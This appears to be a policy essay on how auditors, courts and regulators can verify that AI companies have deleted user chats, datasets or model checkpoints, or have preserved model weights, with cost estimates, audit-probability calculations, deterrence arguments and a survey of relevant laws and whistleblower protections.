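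A company could still hide data in real answers. Models often choose randomly between several plausible words, and small numerical differences between runs make some of those choices hard to check. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that this leaves room for about 0.1 bits of hidden data per token. With 200,000 GPUs each producing 2,000 tokens a second, that is 40 megabits per second, enough to send out a one-terabyte model in under three days. This is a worst case, in which every GPU is busy and the company controls all the answers. Making the model's calculations exactly reproducible would reduce the amount of data a company could hide this way.

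The record also begins only when someone installs the devices. Devices installed in June can't detect a copy that left in May, and they can't detect one that an employee carried out on a drive.

### Counting and inspecting the hardware

To check for copies on drives, the verifier needs to know what storage the company owns and where it is. The purchase and disposal records that auditors use to find forgotten databases can help with this too. The inventory should list each drive's serial number so that an inspector can compare the list with the drives in the racks.

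Cankaya's draft goes further by proposing that guards or cameras continuously monitor who enters the data centre and which devices they touch. Sensors would check for suspicious radio or sound signals, and inspectors would examine randomly chosen components and seals.

Inspecting drives at random, like sampling deletion requests, is good at finding widespread failures. But if one drive in 10,000 holds a hidden checkpoint, a sample of 300 has only a 3% chance of including that drive.

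Cankaya argues that imperfect checks can still deter cheating, because a company that wants to stay undetected has to evade all of them. This argument is persuasive for secret training runs, which may last for months, but less so for a copied checkpoint, because the company has to avoid detection only once and can then keep the copy on a drive in a safe.

Running a hidden model is harder to conceal than storing it. A one-terabyte model needs at least 13 GPUs with 80 gigabytes of memory each. Under Cankaya's proposal, inspectors could detect any model that wasn't on an approved list if it ran on GPUs they were monitoring. So a verifier who can't prove that a checkpoint is gone may still be able to show that nobody is using it in the monitored data centres.

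Much of this equipment doesn't exist yet.

| Check | What exists | What is only a design or an open problem |
|---|---|---|
| Memory wipe | A working test on a Raspberry Pi, and speed tests on server parts | Wiping a full AI server or rack, including its network switches |
| Checkpoint register | Standard tools for hashing files | The independent body, and a reliable way to find omissions |
| Traffic recording | Network taps, and devices that clean up packets | The combined device, and a secure facility for checking the data |
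| Physical monitoring | Guards, cameras and seals | Cheap protection against hidden signals for a whole data centre |

### Small files that are dangerous

A dangerous file may be far smaller than a model. For example, a description of a weakness in a widely used encryption method could fit on three pages. A file that short would fit in the memory that a wipe leaves untouched, and someone who had read it might remember enough to write it again. Searching storage for the file's hash would find exact copies but miss a photograph or a summary.

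Deleting a dangerous file may achieve little if an AI model produced it and the company keeps the model. An employee could give the model the same task again and perhaps get the same result. The company would have to restrict that use of the model as well, and a verifier would have to test the restriction.

Verifying that a dangerous file has been deleted has to begin when the file is created. The company can store the file only in encrypted form, record everyone who opens it and block downloads. When the file is due to be deleted, an auditor can check that the encryption key was destroyed and interview everyone who opened the file. These steps give reasonable evidence that nobody copied the file carelessly, but they cannot rule out that someone deliberately kept its contents.

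### Proving that a company kept a model

On November 4, 2025 (the date given in Haggstrom's *On model weight preservation*), Anthropic committed to preserve rather than delete the weights of all the models it has released publicly "for, at minimum, the lifetime of Anthropic as a company". The commitment also covers models that it puts to significant internal use from then on. Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation* that these steps went beyond anything he had seen at other AI labs.

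Anthropic wanted to keep the option of making old models available again. Its *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* lists the downsides of retiring models, including losses for users who value them, limits on research, and possible risks to safety and to the models' own welfare. Claude Opus 3, which Anthropic retired on January 5, 2026, was the first model to go through the company's full retirement process.

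A promise to keep a file is much easier to verify than a promise to delete it, because one correct answer can show that the file exists. Perito and Tsudik contrast a proof of retrievability, in which a server shows that it still has a client's data, with a proof of erasure, in which a device has to show that it stores nothing else.

An auditor could check a preserved model like this:

1. While the model is still in public use, the auditor runs the stored file and compares its answers with those of the public service.
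2. The auditor picks 30 random numbers. For each one, the auditor computes the hash of that number followed by the whole file, then keeps the numbers and hashes secret.
3. Once a year, the auditor sends the company one of the numbers. The company has to return the matching hash, which it can compute only if it still has access to the file.

The auditor never needs to keep a copy of the weights, and 30 pairs of numbers and hashes take up about two kilobytes. At one gigabyte per second, the company can hash a one-terabyte model in about 17 minutes. At the price Cankaya and colleagues give for hard drives, disk space for three copies of the model would cost less than €60.

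The company can avoid reading the whole file for each check by adding spare blocks, so that any nine tenths of the blocks are enough to rebuild the model. The auditor then asks for a few blocks at random. If the company has lost more than a tenth of all the blocks, 29 requests have at least a 95% chance of revealing the loss.

The first step matters most because without it, a company could register a terabyte of zeros, keep them unchanged and pass every later check. Small numerical differences may prevent the stored model's output from matching the public service's word for word, so the company should also record the hardware, software and settings it used. The auditor's fingerprint should cover the software needed to run the model, since the weights alone may be useless in 20 years.

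### When a company has to both keep and delete

A duty to preserve a model can conflict with a duty to delete it. If a regulator ordered Anthropic to delete one of its released models, in an order like the one against Everalbum, the company would have to obey despite its voluntary promise to keep the weights. Conversely, a court might order a developer to keep a model it had promised to destroy, so that experts in a copyright case could test whether the model reproduced a book.

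A company's own policies can also conflict. Anthropic's October 2024 policy provided for deleting weights that were too dangerous to secure, but its later commitment would require it to preserve them if it had already released the model. The company should state in advance which rule takes priority and who decides.

Privacy creates a more common conflict, because a preserved model keeps whatever it memorised about people, even after it is withdrawn from public use. The ICO expects developers to be able to fulfil people's requests about any model that contains personal data. A company might argue that the law's exception for archives and research allows it to keep an old model, but it would have to show that the exception applies.

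A sealed archive could reduce these conflicts. The company would encrypt the model, delete the readable copies and split the key with an independent custodian. If the duty to keep the model ended, either of them could destroy its share. Until then, the company should describe the model as restricted, not deleted. The verifier would still have to look for readable copies outside the archive.

The annual retention test can't confirm the eventual deletion. If the company stops returning correct hashes, it may have destroyed the model or chosen not to answer. The verifier therefore needs separate evidence that the custodian destroyed its share of the key.

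### Weights that have already left

Once a company publishes a model's weights, anyone can download them and keep copying them after the company has deleted its own files. Someone who steals the weights can also keep copying them and has no reason to take part in a test, and the company may not know about the theft.

Searching public websites for the file's hash can find only exact copies. Before paying for an elaborate wipe, a verifier should therefore ask whether the company ever published the weights, gave them to a partner or suspected a theft. A partner can delete its copy and submit to the same checks. If the weights are already public, proving that the company deleted its own copies does almost nothing to stop other people from getting the model.

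## Choosing a set of checks for three kinds of commitment

Most verifiers lack the money or access to use every check, so they have to choose a combination that suits the promise. Some steps have to come before the deletion because they record evidence that it will remove. Otherwise, it makes sense to start with the cheap checks.

The costs below are illustrative. They are based on a rate of $2,000 a day for an auditor, engineer or lawyer, and they exclude the time the company's own staff spend helping.

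### Chats deleted within 30 days

Suppose a chatbot company promises to erase deleted chats from its live systems within 30 days and from its backups within another 30. A consumer group wants to check this, and the company has agreed to let in an auditor.

| Step | Who does it | Rough cost | What a pass shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Save the terms and get written answers about backups, suppliers and exceptions | Consumer group | 3 days, $6,000 | Both sides agree on what would count as a breach |
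| 2. Open 330 canary accounts and delete the chats on 300 of them | Consumer group | 10 days, $20,000 | Nothing until the auditor searches for the chats |
| 3. Compare the data map with storage inventories and bills | Auditor | 40 days, $80,000 | Few databases are missing from the map |
| 4. Trace the canary chats and 299 random deletion requests through every system | Auditor | 60 days, $120,000 | The failure rate in the searched systems is probably below 1% |
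| 5. Restore a recent backup, and try to restore one that should have expired | Auditor | 15 days, $30,000 | The company repeats deletions after a restoration, and old backups expire |

The total is $256,000, about a quarter of the minimum that Brundage and colleagues estimate for a much broader level 2 audit.

A verifier worried only about errors could skip the comparison with bills and save $80,000. If neglect is the main worry, that comparison is the most valuable step, because the auditor can't trace a chat into a database that nobody has listed. None of the five steps does much against a company that deliberately copies chats to a hidden drive. A verifier who suspects this should spend more on private interviews with staff.

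Even if the company passes every step, some doubt remains about de-identified chats, which the auditor may not recognise, and about any system that engineers build after the auditor leaves.

### How much a passed audit should change belief

The table covers 1,000 hypothetical companies that make this promise about their live systems. The earlier estimate was that 20% would have a systematic failure, not counting concealment. The table splits that 20% evenly between error and neglect and adds 2% for concealment. The split, the 2% and the detection rates are illustrative.

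| Cause of breach | Companies before the audit | Chance that the audit catches it | Companies that still pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error | 100 | 90% | 10 |
| Neglect | 100 | 70% | 30 |
| Concealment | 20 | 10% | 18 |
| No breach | 780 | – | 780 |

Of the 838 companies that pass, 58 are breaking the promise. A pass therefore lowers the probability of a breach from 22% to about 7%. In general, if the probability before the check is *p* and the check catches a share *c* of breaches, the probability after a pass is:

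*p*(1 − *c*) / [*p*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *p*)]

Here *p* is 0.22 and *c* is about 0.74, since the audit catches 162 of the 220 breaches.

The probability of concealment rises from 2.0% to 2.1% because the audit removes many careless companies from the group but hardly any deceitful ones. A company that passes is probably competent, but the verifier has learned almost nothing about whether it is honest.

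About half of the remaining doubt comes from neglect, so the next check should look for forgotten systems. Repeating the same audit would help less than the formula predicts, because it would probably miss the same databases.

A failed audit isn't conclusive either. Suppose the audit also wrongly fails 5% of the 780 compliant companies, perhaps because nobody told the auditor about a legal hold. Then 201 companies fail, and 162 of them (81%) have broken the promise. In his draft on verifying AI agreements, Cankaya recommends testing a verification system in advance to learn what usually causes false alarms, and having both sides agree beforehand on how they will investigate an anomaly. For a deletion audit, they could agree to give the company two weeks to produce a dated record of an exception before the auditor reports a breach.

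### A zero data retention contract

A hospital that sends prompts to a model under a zero data retention contract can start by checking its own systems, where mistakes are easy to find.

| Step | Who does it | Rough cost | What a pass shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Check the retention setting on every account, and search the hospital's request logs for features outside the contract | Hospital's engineers | 4 days, $8,000 | The hospital hasn't caused any storage itself |
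| 2. Get a written list of what the provider may keep, and read the retention tests in its SOC 2 Type II report | Hospital's lawyers and security staff | 4 days, $8,000 | The hospital knows the exceptions, and an accounting firm has tested some controls |
| 3. Send marked prompts every day, and search the provider's logs and storage for them every week | Hospital and an auditor | 30 days a year, $60,000 | No ordinary logging fault is storing prompts in the searched systems |
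| 4. Use attested hardware if the provider offers it, and check the signed report before each prompt | Hospital's engineers | 20 days, $40,000, plus any higher price for the service | Only permitted software handled the prompts |

The search should be weekly because a debugging log may hold prompts for only a week. A monthly search has about a 23% chance (7 in 30) of catching such a log, while a weekly search would almost always catch it. The search needs to be automatic to be affordable, and the auditor should regularly plant a test record to confirm that the search still works.

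A single hospital may lack the bargaining power to get such a search. Several customers could share an auditor, since the auditor could search the same logs for all their marked prompts at once.

The first step and the weekly search should catch most errors. Neglect is harder to find because a forgotten logging tool won't be on the list of places to search. The auditor should therefore compare that list with the provider's payments for logging software. Only attested hardware adds much protection against concealment, and a provider that owns the building housing the hardware might be able to defeat it. A hospital that can't accept that risk should remove patients' details before sending prompts, or run an open-weight model on its own machines.

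The contract may also allow the provider to keep flagged prompts, so a pass doesn't mean that the provider has kept nothing.

### Court-ordered destruction of a dataset or checkpoint

Suppose a judge orders a developer to destroy a collection of pirated books and a checkpoint trained on them. (The *Bartz* settlement covered only the book files.) The deletion happens once, the files to be deleted are known, and the judge can compel access and make the developer pay for a neutral expert.

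| Step | Who does it | Rough cost | What a pass shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Check whether another lawsuit or investigation needs the files as evidence | Lawyers for both sides | 10 days, $20,000 | Destroying the files won't break a known legal hold |
| 2. Hash the files, and list every extract from them and every model derived from them | Neutral expert | 40 days, $80,000 | The order covers specific, identifiable files |
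| 3. Search the company's storage for the hashes and for passages from the books | Neutral expert | 60 days, $120,000 | The expert has found most copies in the disclosed systems |
| 4. Watch the company destroy the files and any keys, then wipe the machines that held them | Neutral expert | 20 days, $40,000, plus lost computing time | The known copies are gone |
| 5. Get a sworn statement from a named executive, and make an unannounced search within a year | Court and neutral expert | 20 days, $40,000 | The files haven't reappeared where the expert looked, and one person is answerable for the claim |

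This comes to $300,000, not counting lost computing time. If a GPU rents for $4 an hour, taking a rack of 72 out of use for a day costs about $7,000. Wiping a data centre with 100,000 GPUs would cost about $9.6 million a day. A judge might consider that worthwhile for a checkpoint that could help someone build a weapon, but probably not for a collection of novels. Nobody has yet demonstrated the method at that scale.

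The search should find most copies that were kept by mistake, such as one in an old backup. The most likely form of neglect is an incomplete list, so the expert should build the list from training logs as well as from what employees remember.

If someone has put the checkpoint on a private drive, the expert probably won't find it. The sworn statement gives some protection because an executive who lies in it commits a crime. But an executive who doesn't know about the drive can sign truthfully, so the judge could require statements from everyone who had permission to copy the file.

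### When cheating doesn't pay

No check can rule out a hidden copy, so the verifier has to rely partly on the company's fear of exposure. *Security Against Covert Adversaries* (Aumann and Lindell, 2009) describes a "covert adversary", a party that is willing to cheat but doesn't want to be caught. Earlier work in cryptography had mostly assumed either that cheats would follow the protocol while trying to learn more than they should, or that they would do anything at all. Aumann and Lindell thought that many companies fall in between, because embarrassment and bad press would do them too much harm.

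Their protocols guarantee that if a cheating strategy would succeed with probability *p*, the honest parties catch it with probability at least *ε* × *p*, where *ε* is called the deterrence factor. Accepting an *ε* below 1 makes the protocols much more efficient. In one of them, a party sends several encrypted versions of a calculation and the other party opens all but one, chosen at random. With ten versions, a single faulty one has a one in ten chance of staying unopened.

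Cankaya sums up the consequence as a rule: a company has no reason to cheat if

chance of detection × cost of being caught > expected gain

Suppose, for illustration, that a developer could gain $20 million by training a model on chats it had promised to delete, and would lose $25 million in fines and legal fees if caught. The chance of detection would have to exceed 80% to deter the developer. If exposure would also drive away customers and cost $200 million in total, a chance above 10% would be enough.

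These figures assume that the developer keeps the AI model after getting caught. Aumann and Lindell also define a stricter version of their security model, in which a cheat who gets caught gains nothing. They compare the weaker version to letting a captured bank robber keep the money. An order to delete the AI model, like the one against Everalbum, also takes away the cheat's gain. In the $25 million example, it would lower the necessary chance of detection from 80% to 44%, or 20 / (20 + 25).

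The model is harder to apply to deletion than to cryptography. Aumann and Lindell can prove the value of *ε* because any cheating has to happen in messages that the other party receives. A company that promised to delete data could keep a copy on a drive in a safe, and nobody can calculate the chance of finding it, so the value of *ε* for deletion is a guess.

The verifier also has to convince other people that the company cheated. If an auditor has a 30% chance of finding a hidden copy but the company can blame a software bug half the time, the chance of both finding the copy and convincing others is only 15%. Cankaya warns that deterrence weakens when a cheat can pass off an anomaly as a malfunction. This is another reason to record the files, the deadline and the exceptions in advance, since the record leaves the company fewer excuses.

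Deterrence also has less effect on a company close to bankruptcy, which may have little left to lose. It does not directly prevent errors and neglect, since nobody chooses them, but the threat of a large fine can persuade a company to look for forgotten databases.

### What the law adds to the cost

| Law | What it covers | Maximum penalty | Does it reach deletion commitments? |
|---|---|---|---|
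| US FTC Act | Deceptive or unfair business practices, whether or not the company meant to deceive | Usually an order for a first breach; $53,088 per violation of an order (2025 figure) | Yes, if the company made the promise to customers |
| EU GDPR | Handling of personal data, including how long a company keeps them | €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher | Yes, for personal data, even if the company promised nothing |
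| California's SB 53 | Frontier developers' statements about catastrophic risk, and large developers' compliance with their own safety frameworks | $1 million per violation | Only for some promises about dangerous models |
| Court order | Whatever the judge has ordered | Set by the judge for contempt of court | Yes, for the files it names |

The FTC Act is the law that best fits a broken deletion promise, but the penalty for a first breach can be mild. Everalbum had to delete its models but paid no fine. The larger threat is that each violation of the resulting FTC order can bring a separate penalty.

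*October 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the FTC has already sent subpoenas to OpenAI and Anthropic asking for privacy policies, marketing materials and documents on recent security incidents. Privacy policies contain deletion promises, so the FTC could compare them with what the companies do. But the other documents it asked for suggest that it is mainly interested in safety incidents.

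The GDPR has the highest maximum fine. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €800 million. Actual fines are usually much lower, like the €300,000 that EXTIA paid. The GDPR can also apply to a zero data retention contract. A provider that keeps a customer's prompts for its own purposes becomes legally responsible for them, as if it had collected the data itself. The GDPR doesn't cover a checkpoint or dangerous file that contains no personal data.

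SB 53 could help with some of those. The law (California Legislature, *Senate Bill No. 53*, 2025) took effect in January 2026 and applies to developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Its definition of catastrophic risk includes risks from *storing* a model, so a developer that falsely said it had destroyed a checkpoint capable of helping to make a biological weapon might be making a false statement about catastrophic risk. The law does not cover the deletion of users' chats.

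A statement made in good faith is exempt if it was reasonable in the circumstances, so an executive who reasonably believed that engineers had destroyed the checkpoint would not be liable for saying so. But developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also follow their published safety frameworks, and that duty has no such exemption. If a framework promised to delete dangerous weights and the company forgot one copy, the state could seek a penalty even though nobody lied.

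Only California's attorney general can bring such a case. Amendments cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, according to an analysis by the California Legislature. By the rule above, a $1 million penalty can't deter a company from keeping a checkpoint worth $20 million, even if detection is certain. The state also needs a way to detect false statements. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting the law into practice, concludes that California still needs to strengthen its system for evaluating AI.

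New York and Illinois have passed similar laws, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). Congress could override some of these state laws. The draft federal bill that Anthropic circulated in October would have overridden SB 53, but Lau and colleagues report that the company later said it would revise that wording.

The largest costs may come from lawsuits. In August 2026, Meta, which denied the allegations, agreed to pay up to $17.1 billion to settle claims by 52 attorneys general that its platforms harmed children (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *August 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). The case was not about deletion, but it shows how much a company can lose when many states act together. Meta also had to accept an independent auditor, which raises the chance of detecting any later breach.

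### Protection for people who report a breach

Insiders who could expose a hidden copy may lose a lot by speaking out. In 2024, the OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo risked nearly $2 million in equity by refusing to sign a lifelong agreement not to criticise the company, as Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) recount in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*. OpenAI backed down after press coverage.

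The United States has no general federal whistleblower law, and most state laws protect only people who report a legal violation. Those state laws are often enough when a company keeps chats it promised to delete. An engineer in California who discovers this can report a suspected violation of the FTC Act, and the state's general whistleblower law (section 1102.5 of the Labor Code) should protect her. A colleague who finds a checkpoint that the company had promised to destroy has weaker protection, because breaking that promise may not be illegal.

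SB 53 adds protection for employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. They can report a serious danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of SB 53, to the attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. If an employee shows that a report contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have dismissed them anyway. A storage engineer probably doesn't qualify for this extra protection, and the legislature removed contractors from the bill. The protection also doesn't cover telling a newspaper, as Christopher Wylie did about Cambridge Analytica.

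Sayidali and colleagues favour the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a federal bill still not enacted in August 2026. It would protect people who report a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security, even if no law had been broken. The bill would help someone who reported a hidden checkpoint more than someone who reported retained chats, which rarely endanger public safety. The EU's 2019 whistleblower directive is better suited to reports of retained chats because it covers breaches of privacy law and protects contractors as well as employees.

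A verifier can partly fill these gaps by contract. Before an audit, the company could release its staff and contractors in writing from any confidentiality duty that would stop them from talking to the auditor, and promise not to punish them for talking.

### Objections to heavier verification

Companies can reasonably object to the cost. The $256,000 audit of deleted chats would cost half a cent per user for a service with 50 million users, but almost $13 per user for a startup with 20,000. Ten days of canary tests and searches might be enough for the startup, and would cost $1 per user. Cankaya expects companies and governments to accept equipment that monitors whole data centres if it costs less than 10% as much as the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1%.

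Another objection is that verifiers could leak trade secrets or users' data. Working on site with search tools that hide the text already reduces this risk. Cankaya would go further by having a sealed system examine the records and release only an answer in a format both sides have agreed on. For a deletion audit, the answer could be just the number of overdue chats.

The hardest objection to answer is that verification can create new copies of the data the company is supposed to delete. Auditors can reduce this problem by using hashes and canary accounts, and by destroying restored backups before leaving. These measures don't work for traffic recording, because the record from a data centre that serves a chatbot would include every user's prompts. A company with a zero data retention contract would have to break its promise to customers to prove that it hadn't secretly sent out a checkpoint.

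Destroying the record's encryption keys after 30 days would still mean 30 days of retention. A better option would be to limit full recording to data centres that only train models. Verifiers would then have to accept weaker evidence about checkpoints in the data centres that serve users. That seems reasonable, because recording every conversation would expose millions of people's data to guard against a copy that may not exist.
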